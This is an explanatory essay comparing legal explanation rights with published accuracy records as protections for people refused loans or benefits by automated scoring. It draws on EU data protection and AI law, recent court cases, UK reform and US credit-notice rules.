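# Explanation rights and track records as grounds for trusting algorithmic decisions

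## Two grounds for accepting an automated decision

Banks, public agencies and employers use computer systems to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a benefit or a job interview and who is suspected of fraud. Such a system typically uses patterns from past cases to turn a person's data into a score. The affected person can rarely see how the system produced it.

The deploying institution, which uses the system and is responsible for its decisions, can offer that person two kinds of assurance. The first is an explanation of the decision. European data protection law, United States credit law and the rules of fair procedure for government bodies each contain some form of explanation right, a legal entitlement to learn how or why an automated decision was made. The second is a track record, which is measured evidence of how often the system's outputs have been right, on which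 cases and for whom. Some philosophers defend relying on a good record by appealing to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs.

A woman applies to her bank for a loan, and the bank runs her data through a scoring system and refuses her. It could then send her one of two letters. In a reasons letter, the bank would name the high credit card balances and short credit history that counted against her. In a record letter, it would give no reasons but would report that 180 of 1,000 past borrowers with her score defaulted, and that an outside auditor has confirmed the figure.

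She can use the reasons letter to check facts. She knows her own card balances, so if she cleared them in March and the bank's data date from January, she has grounds to complain. She can also plan to pay the cards down, let her credit history grow and apply again next year, though she doesn't learn how far the balances would have to fall. She cannot find out whether these two facts deserve the weight they carry in the score, or whether the system is good at identifying people who will default.

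Lenders in the United States have an official template for such a letter, the *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. Its sample reasons include "type of occupation" and the number of recent inquiries on the applicant's credit report. The applicant also learns that she can get a free copy of that report within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate in it. The reasons can be very vague. Under the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The template also includes one element of the record letter, a sentence explaining that the points are based on the repayment histories of many customers, but it gives no default rate.

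The applicant learns from the record letter that people with her score default 18% of the time, which is enough to judge whether the refusal makes commercial sense. Suppose the bank earns *m* on each dollar it lends to people who repay and loses *l* on each dollar it lends to people who default. Lending at this score is profitable only if 0.82*m* exceeds 0.18*l*, so *m* must be more than about 22% of *l*. A bank that loses half of what it lends to defaulters would need to earn about 11 cents on each dollar it lends to everyone else to break even. The refusal may therefore make commercial sense even though 820 of the 1,000 borrowers repaid.

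The same figure does not let her find a mistake in her own case. If the bank has put a stranger's debt on her file, the 18% is accurate for a group she does not belong to, and the auditor's confirmation does not reveal the error. She also does not know what to change before she applies again. A bank could send both letters, but considering them separately makes it easier to see which protection each provides.

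### Secrecy and complexity

If the applicant could follow the calculation from her data to the refusal, she would have little need of either letter. A system is opaque when secrecy, complexity or both prevent a person from fully following its steps from input to output. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine the three justifications that institutions usually give for opacity: people would game the system, competitors would steal it, and nobody could understand it anyway. They advise against taking any of these at face value, because an institution that decides on the public's behalf can also use opacity to hide bias or poor work. New York City's school officials, for example, cite both gaming and trade secrecy to keep the details of their admissions lottery from parents.

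Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. They argue that disclosure seriously raises the risk of gaming only when four conditions hold: the system's measure is a loose proxy for what the institution wants to know, the disclosure concerns something people can change, the change is worth the effort or expense, and it improves their score without improving their true eligibility. An applicant who reads the reasons letter and moves her card debt to a lender that does not report to the credit bureau has gamed the score, but one who pays off the debt has not, because she has become a better risk.

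The argument for trade secrecy is that developers need time without imitators to earn back their investment. This argument is weak when a government agency builds its own system or pays a developer for a custom one, because the public has already paid for the development. It is stronger for a product that a company sells off the shelf.

Complexity is a different obstacle, and publishing the code does not remove it. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), machine learning can produce a reliable prediction function that people still find largely incomprehensible, and the process by which a neural network arrives at that function is also hard to understand. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, distinguishes two meanings of this sort of opacity. The first is a property of the algorithm, which has so many interacting parts that little can be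 said about why it behaves as it does. The second is a limit on people, who cannot know, individually or as a group, which functions, variables and data were relevant to a given output. The SAFE Finance Blog reports that the EU's Court of Justice held that giving a consumer a complex mathematical formula is not a sufficient explanation.

Yet the institution is partly responsible for how complex its system is. Cofone and Strandburg point out that it chooses the type of model, that a more explainable one often performs nearly as well, and that it can disclose the objective and training data even for an inscrutable model. It can also publish error rates without exposing trade secrets or helping anyone game the score. They propose treating lopsided error rates as an easily obtained warning sign that should oblige the institution to explain more. An institution can therefore send a record letter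 about a system that nobody understands. It can also send a reasons letter about such a system, but the stated reasons may not be faithful, meaning that they may not report what the system actually did.

### Three questions about one refusal

Arguments over opaque systems often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the institution may rely on the system, whether the affected person has good grounds to accept the result, and what the institution owes that person.

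Whether the bank may rely on its scoring system depends on its evidence of the system's performance and on whether the law permits the system's use. That evidence can be second-hand. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports on a survey, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, that about 100 British firms completed. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they knew these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances of safety. The sample is small, and the firms reported on themselves, so they more likely overstated their knowledge than understated it. A bank that relies on such assurances holds something like a record letter from its supplier,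 quite possibly one that no auditor has checked.

A person's grounds for accepting a result about them depend on what they know, which may include facts that the system's developers never collected. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital with a model that predicts chronic fatigue from lifestyle and basic health history. The model rates Yaojun, a vegan, as high-risk. For most vegans this prediction would make some sense, since a diet low in iron can cause anaemia and therefore fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, the hospital can have good grounds for using it while Yaojun has good grounds for thinking he is among the 5% it gets wrong.

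Someone can also have reason to think a decision is correct when the system that made it should not be in use. For example, a loan applicant who knows she is about to lose her job has reason to think the refusal is correct, even if the bank's system is shoddy and the bank should never have bought it.

Accuracy does not obviously settle what the institution owes her, morally or legally. Suppose the bank's system is very accurate and she knows nothing that casts doubt on the result. If explanations matter only as a way of catching errors, she has lost little by not getting one, but if people in power must answer to those they refuse, the bank still owes her an explanation.

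### Justification, contesting and recourse

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes for which a person may want information about a decision. Justification concerns whether the system as a whole is reliable, fair and lawful enough to use at all, considering everybody it might affect. Contesting means using information about a past decision to demand that the institution review or reverse it. Recourse means finding out what the person should change to get a better decision next time.

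The burden falls on different people in each case. Developers and deploying institutions have to show that a system is reliable. Because this takes statistical skill, Huang and Grote compare it to public trust in science, where experts produce the evidence and the public is entitled to assurance that it exists and meets proper standards. When a decision is contested, the affected person has to detect the error herself and faces an institution that may prefer her not to. Huang and Grote therefore require only enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review, not proof that would overturn the decision. Recourse is more cooperative, because the person takes the decision as sound and asks for advice.

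The record letter is useful almost only for justification. The reasons letter is useful for both contesting and recourse, though not equally, because information that helps with one often doesn't help with the other. Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ in a person's data for the result to change, show this clearly. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's system rejects Kenji. He would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The fact about experience gives him recourse, since he can work for another year. The fact about race gives him no recourse, but he needs it to contest the decision. Both statements are true, and an employer that may choose which one to send him has an obvious reason to send the one about experience.

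Sometimes neither reasons nor a track record is the best tool. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show too high a ratio of debt to income. The recorded ratio is wrong, perhaps because the data are out of date. A counterfactual explanation would expose the mistake if it happened to give the threshold and she worked out that she was already below it. The bank could more simply show her the data it holds and ask her to confirm them before it decides.

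### Six tests of protection

Comparing explanation rights with track records requires saying what counts as protecting a person affected by an automated decision. Six tests cover most of what that person has at stake.

The most basic question is how many decisions are wrong, and the answer depends heavily on what "wrong" means. *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (2024), by the German research institute iff, reports a survey in which 50 credit institutions and 50 online retailers estimated that about 6% of credit refusals are unjustified. Typical cases were a settled bill recorded as a default, a missing credit history, and a payment missed during a long hospital stay. These are the lenders' own estimates, and the credit bureau SCHUFA paid for the study. Under a stricter definition, which counts a refusal as wrong whenever the applicant would have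 repaid, the record letter implies an error rate of 82% for people with that score, provided that new applicants behave like the past borrowers.

A second test is whether anyone finds the wrong decisions, and a third is whether the institution then corrects them for the individual. SCHUFA told iff that 31% of the individual queries it handled in 2023 concerned negative entries, and that 15% of those complaints were justified and led it to correct its data. So people do find errors by complaining, but the figure covers only those who noticed an entry and complained. Correcting an entry also doesn't by itself get the person a loan, because the lender still has to look at the application again.

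A fourth test is whether discrimination against groups comes to light, and a single letter is poorly suited to revealing it. Cofone and Strandburg describe a CV-screening system, developed by Amazon, that put women at a disadvantage. Amazon discovered this by testing the system, and a rejected applicant could hardly have seen the pattern from her own rejection. Comparisons across many people can also miss discrimination against an individual. Huang and Grote note that a model may perform equally well for every demographic group and still reject someone who would have been accepted had only their race been different.

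A fifth test is whether people can plan around the rules behind a decision. SCHUFA, which holds data on about 68 million people in Germany, has introduced a new score that runs from 100 to 999 points. SCHUFA says the score consists of twelve criteria whose points anyone can add up. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), reviews complaints from March to May 2026 by people who still could not tell which factors had lowered their score or how to raise it. Others understood the criteria but resented them. One man who regularly compared prices had lost points for changing providers. Rules that people can plan around also influence how they live, and some people felt obliged to avoid changing providers to protect their score.

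The last test is how much effort a protection demands of the affected person. One man in vzbv's review wanted SCHUFA to correct how long he had lived at his address, and learned that he would first have to pay for an official certificate of residence. Another wrote to ask for information and a correction and got no reply. vzbv chose these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how common such problems are. Contesting a decision can also require specialist knowledge. Yaojun could dispute his prediction only because he knew about iron, anaemia and his own blood disorder, and Huang and Grote suggest that people in his position may need a case worker with medical, legal or statistical knowledge.

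## The right to an explanation in European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives a person refused a bank loan something close to a letter stating the reasons. No single article grants this. Lawyers have to derive it from Articles 13, 14, 15 and 22, read with recital 71. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide courts in interpreting an EU law but are not binding by themselves. Until 2025, it was unclear whether these texts together created a right to an explanation.

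### Which decisions trigger the right

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. An institution may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

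Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might argue that it does not apply if an employee sees the score and clicks "refuse". The ride-hailing company Uber made a similar argument after it deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal whom its software had flagged for fraud. It maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's part in the decisions had been little more than symbolic, so the deactivations counted as automated and Uber had to explain them. In parallel rulings, the court ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to explain parts of the systems that allocated rides and set pay, including a "fraud probability score" that Ola calculated for its drivers.

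In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, closed a bigger gap. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. On SCHUFA's reading, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

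The Court did not define "draws strongly". Suppose a bank's staff look at 100 applications with scores below the cut-off. If they refuse 97, the score has in effect determined the outcome. If they approve 40 after reading the files, it probably hasn't. The 60 unsuccessful applicants may then have no right to learn how the bureau scored them, although the score could have hurt them just as much. Whether someone gets an explanation depends partly on how the lender organises its work, which applicants can rarely see.

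### What the institution must disclose

When an institution collects a person's data for a decision that falls under Article 22, it must tell her that it makes automated decisions and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for her. Article 13 covers data she supplies herself, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau. At any later time, she can use Article 15 to request the same information and a copy of her data. The institution must answer concisely and in plain language.

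Article 22(3) then entitles her to have a human at the institution step in, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. This provision applies to decisions based on a contract or on consent. If a law authorises the automation, that law must contain its own safeguards. Article 22(3) does not specify how thoroughly the human must review the case or when the institution must change its decision. On a literal reading, a bank complies if an employee reconsiders the application and refuses it again.

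### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

Scholars were arguing about the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" before the regulation applied. In 2016 Goodman and Flaxman of Oxford wrote in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the regulation would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least describe how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that people could tell which features matter most, or whether members of a minority are less likely to get a loan.

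Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguish between how a system works in general and why it reached a particular decision. An institution can describe the general workings before making any decision, but it can give reasons for a decision only afterwards. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the institution collects the data, so they argue that these articles can only require the general description. Since Article 15 uses the same words, it presumably requires the same thing. Recital 71 does mention an explanation of a decision already reached, but recitals are not legally binding. The drafting history also supports their reading, because the European Parliament had wanted to list an explanation among the safeguards in a binding article, and the final text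 left it out.

On this reading, a bank could send every applicant the same page stating that it considers income, debts and payment history, and a refused applicant would not learn why she was refused.

Selbst and Powles objected later that year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that explanations of a system in general cannot be so neatly separated from explanations of particular decisions. If a score adds up fixed points for income, age and debts, anyone who has the full table of points and the applicant's data can work out why she got her score. They also proposed interpreting "meaningful" according to the information's purpose. The information should at least enable the person to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

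Despite the titles of their papers, both sides thought that people should get explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi thought that the legislators had failed to provide a clear right to them, and wanted the law improved. The disagreement mattered in practice because companies had to decide what to send to people who asked for an explanation, and for several years they could pick the reading of the law that cost them least.

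### A phone contract for €10 a month

The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a contract worth €10 a month with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic involved. The company sued, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her any more than it already had, and lost. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand how the company had arrived at her score from the information it had given her. Dun & Bradstreet had told her, for example, that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

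CK now had a final, enforceable ruling but still no explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her application on the ground that the company had already done enough, although it had provided nothing new since losing. She went to court again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company was also to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

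The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check. The information Dun & Bradstreet sent CK, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good. Yet the assessment the phone operator received had led it to treat her as unable to pay €10 a month, so it was very unlikely that both reflected the same calculation.

The Court of Justice of the EU began by comparing the language versions of Article 15. The Dutch word for "meaningful" suggests useful information, the Romanian word relevant information, and the German and English words information that is both intelligible and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must satisfy all of them. It then considered the purpose of the information, which is that people cannot usefully state their view or contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The Court concluded that Article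 15 gives the affected person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result in her case.

This covers both things that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had distinguished. The Court's reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles, since the Court derived the content of the explanation from the rights it is supposed to serve. Recital 71 is still not binding by itself, but the Court used it to interpret a binding article.

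The Court did not accept the expert's list as a model for explanations, however. It ruled out both a bare formula and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court of Justice of the EU added in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that she must also be able to understand how the company used them. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

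The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed such counterfactual explanations as a way to explain decisions without revealing a system's inner workings. A counterfactual explanation could tell the loan applicant how far her card balances would have to fall for her to get the loan. In CK's case, it might have been awkward for the company, because the expert mentioned date of birth, address and sex among the data behind the factors. A truthful answer could conceivably have been that she would have passed if she had lived in another district.

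Like the reasons letter, the explanation the Court requires would not show CK whether the score is reliable, and the Court did not discuss error rates. The right to an explanation is also not enough by itself to deal with a wrong entry in the file. For that, the Court pointed to the opening sentence of Article 15, which entitles people to see their data and so to check whether they are correct.

Dun & Bradstreet also claimed trade secrecy. Under an Austrian provision, people generally had no right of access where it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot decide the result in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must instead give the material to the data protection authority or a court,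 which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the underlying dispute, so the case went back to Vienna. By then more than five years had passed since CK won her ruling against Dun & Bradstreet.

### Who checks that an explanation is true

A false explanation can be as concise and intelligible as a true one. The Vienna court worried that the right would be useless if companies could send incorrect information that no one could verify, and the Court of Justice of the EU only partly addressed this concern. It held that CK may see the credit profile that was sent to the phone operator. If the Vienna court establishes that this profile differed from what Dun & Bradstreet told her, the company must also explain the difference. But the Court did not adopt the expert's proposal to give CK a list of comparison scores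 so that she could test the calculation herself.

Other people's scores are personal data, so under the judgment a company that objects to disclosing them must give them to the authority or court. A judge could then check the company's account of CK's score against them. But the Court described the purpose of this step as balancing interests and did not expressly tell judges to verify anything. Data protection authorities are in a stronger position than the affected person in any case, because the GDPR lets them demand from a company all the information they need for their work.

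Someone usually has to complain before an authority looks at an individual explanation, and people complain when something seems wrong. CK had an unusually strong clue because she was refused despite a very good score. If the company had sent her a mediocre score and a plausible list of reasons, she would have had little cause for suspicion. The loan applicant could be in this position. Suppose the bank tells her that high card balances were decisive, when it was her postcode. She knows her balances are high, so she believes the letter. She pays off the cards and applies again, and the bank refuses her again. The letter did not show her how to get the loan, and it also kept her from contesting the use of her postcode.

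Even a court order does not guarantee a proper explanation. In October 2023, a district court in Amsterdam found that Uber had still not complied with the order to explain its deactivation of two of the drivers, and that it owed €584,000 in penalties. A trade union and a campaign organisation supported the drivers. Few people would probably go that far over a phone contract, and CK was remarkably persistent in a dispute over €10 a month.

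### Explanation and accuracy in the AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 EU law with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, has elements of both the reasons letter and the record letter. Article 86 gives an affected person the right to obtain from the institution using the AI system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

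Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. The 60 applicants whose files the bank's staff had actually read could ask for an explanation under it if the score came from a high-risk AI system. For fully automated decisions, the GDPR remains the main route, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a customer whose bank blocks her account because fraud-detection software flagged her cannot rely on that entry.

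Article 15 of the AI Act, which is unrelated to Article 15 of the GDPR, covers accuracy. It requires developers to design high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers must also state the accuracy levels, and the measures they used, in the instructions that accompany the system. The bank that uses the system therefore receives a track record of sorts, but Article 15 does not give the applicant a right to see it. Nor does it set a minimum by which she could judge whether the system is accurate enough. On the face of the text, an explanation under Article 86 need not include the accuracy figure either. The act thus requires the developer to give the bank evidence of accuracy and the bank to give the applicant reasons, but it does not require anyone to give her both.

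Article 15 would have applied to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the EU confirmed compromise text on Digital Omnibus on AI* records that on 13 May 2026 the member states confirmed the deal to delay these rules. The delay also covers the duty to tell people that an institution has used a high-risk system in a decision about them. Without that notice, few people will know to ask for an explanation. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which kept its original date. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

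### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed to amend the GDPR, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The proposal would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that institutions may make such decisions "only where" one of the three existing conditions holds. It adds that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could make it instead. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

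The change from a right to a permission is smaller than it looks, since "only where" and "not unless" mean the same thing. It may still affect how judges read the article in doubtful cases, because courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly. The added words about necessity matter more. An applicant can currently argue that her bank does not need to automate its refusals because its staff could read the files. Under the Commission's text, that argument would fail. She would still have a right to an explanation, because that right also applies to lawful automated decisions. If banks responded by fully automating more decisions, more applicants would gain this right, but fewer would have a person review their application.

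The member states, which negotiate as the Council of the EU, at first seemed unwilling to change Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to have dropped the Commission's changes to it. Later drafts revisited the article. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, appears to phrase it as a right again, and keeps human intervention and the right to contest. Its recital on Article 22 still includes the Commission's point about necessity, that a company could automate a decision even though a human could also take it. Where several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive one.

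The June draft leaves Article 15 of the GDPR unchanged, but it changes the grounds on which a company may charge for a request or refuse it. The Commission had wanted to cover people who abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". This could cause trouble for anyone contesting a decision, because an applicant who wants a loan or a driver who wants his account back always has another purpose. Uber and Ola had accused the drivers in Amsterdam of abusing their data rights, without success. The Council of the EU seems to have preferred a test of demonstrable abusive intention. Its examples include a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for some benefit, and a request made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company might try to use the second example against someone gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

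The draft would also exempt some small businesses, such as craftsmen, from the duty to inform their customers under Article 13. The exemption does not cover businesses that make automated decisions under Article 22, so it should not reduce what loan applicants learn.

The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a failed attempt. The agreed text is a later revision and may differ in detail from the June draft. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament is due to settle its own position in February. The package will therefore miss the EU heads of government's target of agreement by the end of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. The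 two institutions can start negotiating only once Parliament has a position, and the present Article 22 applies until they agree on a final text.

### The United Kingdom's reform

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and has already changed it more than the proposal under discussion in Brussels would. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. British institutions may now make most significant decisions by purely automated means without having to show that a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has consented. They still need a general legal basis for using the data, and decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, remain tightly restricted.

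The act now relies mainly on safeguards that apply after the decision. The institution must give the person information about the decision, let her make representations, and enable her to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a decision should still fall under the rules if an employee merely clicks "refuse". The Amsterdam judges applied roughly the same standard to Uber.

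The extent of a British institution's duty to explain is less certain. The United Kingdom's version of Article 15 still entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. But British courts do not have to follow judgments that the Court of Justice has issued since the end of 2020, though they may take them into account. A customer in London who receives a puzzling credit score can therefore rely on much the same wording as CK did, but not on a binding ruling that this wording gives a right to an explanation.

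## Reasons for credit refusals in United States law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) gives a refused loan applicant in the United States the right to demand reasons, whether a loan officer, a scoring system or both made the decision. A lender there could not avoid giving them by arguing, as Uber did in Amsterdam, that its staff had reviewed the cases. Congress passed the act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, religion, age and several other grounds, and added the duty to give reasons.

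The Senate committee that reported on the 1976 amendments gave three purposes for this duty. Having to state reasons would make it harder for lenders to discriminate unnoticed. Refused applicants would learn from the letter where their credit standing fell short, which would help them do better next time. And if the lender had acted on wrong or incomplete information, they could use the same letter to correct it and contest the decision.

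### What a lender has to send

Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under ECOA, requires a lender to send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit or worsens a customer's terms. The definition of adverse action excludes some refusals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), part of the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, a refusal doesn't count if the applicant accepts a counteroffer. Someone who asks for $10,000 and accepts $4,000 therefore has no right under ECOA to learn why the lender refused the rest. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* also excludes card payments that fail in a shop because the circumstances suggest fraud.

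Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it can include its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be "specific" and include the principal ones. The lender cannot simply write that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

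Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender also can't just tick the nearest item on a printed checklist. In an example the CFPB gives with its sample forms, a lender that considers references from banks but not from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references". Writing "insufficient credit references" could lead the applicant to collect references that the lender would ignore.

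Many lenders combine a score with human judgment, and the reasons they give must come from the stage the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down because her job looks insecure, the letter must name the job, even if her card balances also lowered her score. If her score is neither high enough to pass nor low enough to fail, and the officer then refuses her, the letter must give reasons from both stages. The 60 applicants in the earlier example, whose files the bank's staff read before refusing them, would all have a right to reasons in the United States, though they might have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

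These rules are strict about accuracy but lax about detail, so a reason as vague as "length of residence" is still enough.

### Choosing reasons from a score

Suppose the bank gives applicants points for three factors and approves anyone with a total of at least 75. The applicant has 45. Since she could have done better on all three factors, the bank needs a way to choose which to put in the letter. The CFPB describes two methods. The bank can compare her points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Under either method, the factor with the largest shortfall is the main reason.

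| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 20 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| Length of history | 15 | 30 | 15 | 32 | 17 |
| Recent inquiries | 10 | 15 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 90 | 45 | 76 | 31 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on card use when the bank compares her with everyone who applied. If it compares her only with those who narrowly passed, length of credit history becomes her largest shortfall and card use comes second. The bank could send her either result in an accurate and lawful letter.

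So the bank cannot find the main reason for her refusal in its scorecard alone. Her combined points on all three factors left her 30 short, and one factor becomes the main reason only when she is compared with some other group of people. The main reason can change even if she and the scorecard stay the same. For example, a bank campaign that attracted people with heavy card debts might lower the average for card use from 45 to 30. If the other averages stayed the same, the comparison with all applicants would then also make length of history her main reason.

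The choice of method affects what she does next. She may be able to pay down her cards within months, but her credit history grows only with time. She can't learn from either letter how much improvement would be enough. If she raised her points for card use to the average of 45, her total would be 70 and the bank would refuse her again. A counterfactual explanation could prevent this by listing changes that would together bring her total to 75. The EU's Court of Justice suggested that such an explanation could satisfy the GDPR, but Regulation B does not require one.

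With only three factors, the bank could avoid the problem by listing them all. But the commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so on a scorecard with 30 factors, the method largely determines which four she is told. The commentary also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results to either of these. Since the two can give different results, lenders have considerable latitude. This weakens the commentary's rule that a lender may not leave out a principal reason, because the method also determines which reasons are principal.

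Both methods assume that each factor adds its own points to the score. In a more complex model, the effect of an applicant's card balances may depend on her income and many other factors. The lender then has to estimate how much each factor contributed, and the estimates may not accurately reflect how the model produced its result.

### Key factors and credit report errors

If the bank used a score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the notice to include the score and, in a second list, up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent inquiries are among them. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) added the score and related information to the model notices after Congress expanded the act.

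The bank may not send an applicant the key factors behind the bureau's score in place of the principal reasons for its refusal. Her score might be mediocre because of her card balances, while the bank refused her because her income was too low for the loan. She would not learn about the income problem from the key factors alone. The credit bureau can't explain the refusal, as the sample notices state, but the bank must. American law therefore largely avoids the gap that the Court of Justice had to close in the SCHUFA case.

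The notice is most useful for correcting errors when a reason doesn't match what the applicant knows. If she reads "delinquent credit obligations" and has never missed a payment, she can order her free credit report and dispute the entry. But even if the dispute succeeds, Regulation B does not require the bank to reconsider her application. The GDPR, by contrast, gives people a right to contest at least some fully automated refusals.

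There is little direct evidence on how often notices lead people to correct errors. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission published in 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports. About 26% found at least one error that might affect their score, 21% obtained a change to a report after disputing it, and 13% saw their score change. Errors were common enough to make a prompt to check worthwhile. But researchers had invited these consumers to check their reports and guided them through it. An applicant alone with a refusal letter might not check her report, and would probably find fewer errors if she did.

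It is also unclear how well applicants understand the reasons. The CFPB's advice about four reasons is a judgment about what people can absorb, and the commentary cites no test of that judgment. An applicant who reads "type of occupation" learns that her job counted against her, but not which jobs would have earned more points. Even much more detailed information can fail to help, as it did for some people who complained about SCHUFA's new score.

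### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on how the notice rules apply to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that lenders break the law if their models are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the checklists in the sample forms. If a model rejects someone because of her profession, for example, the lender shouldn't tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

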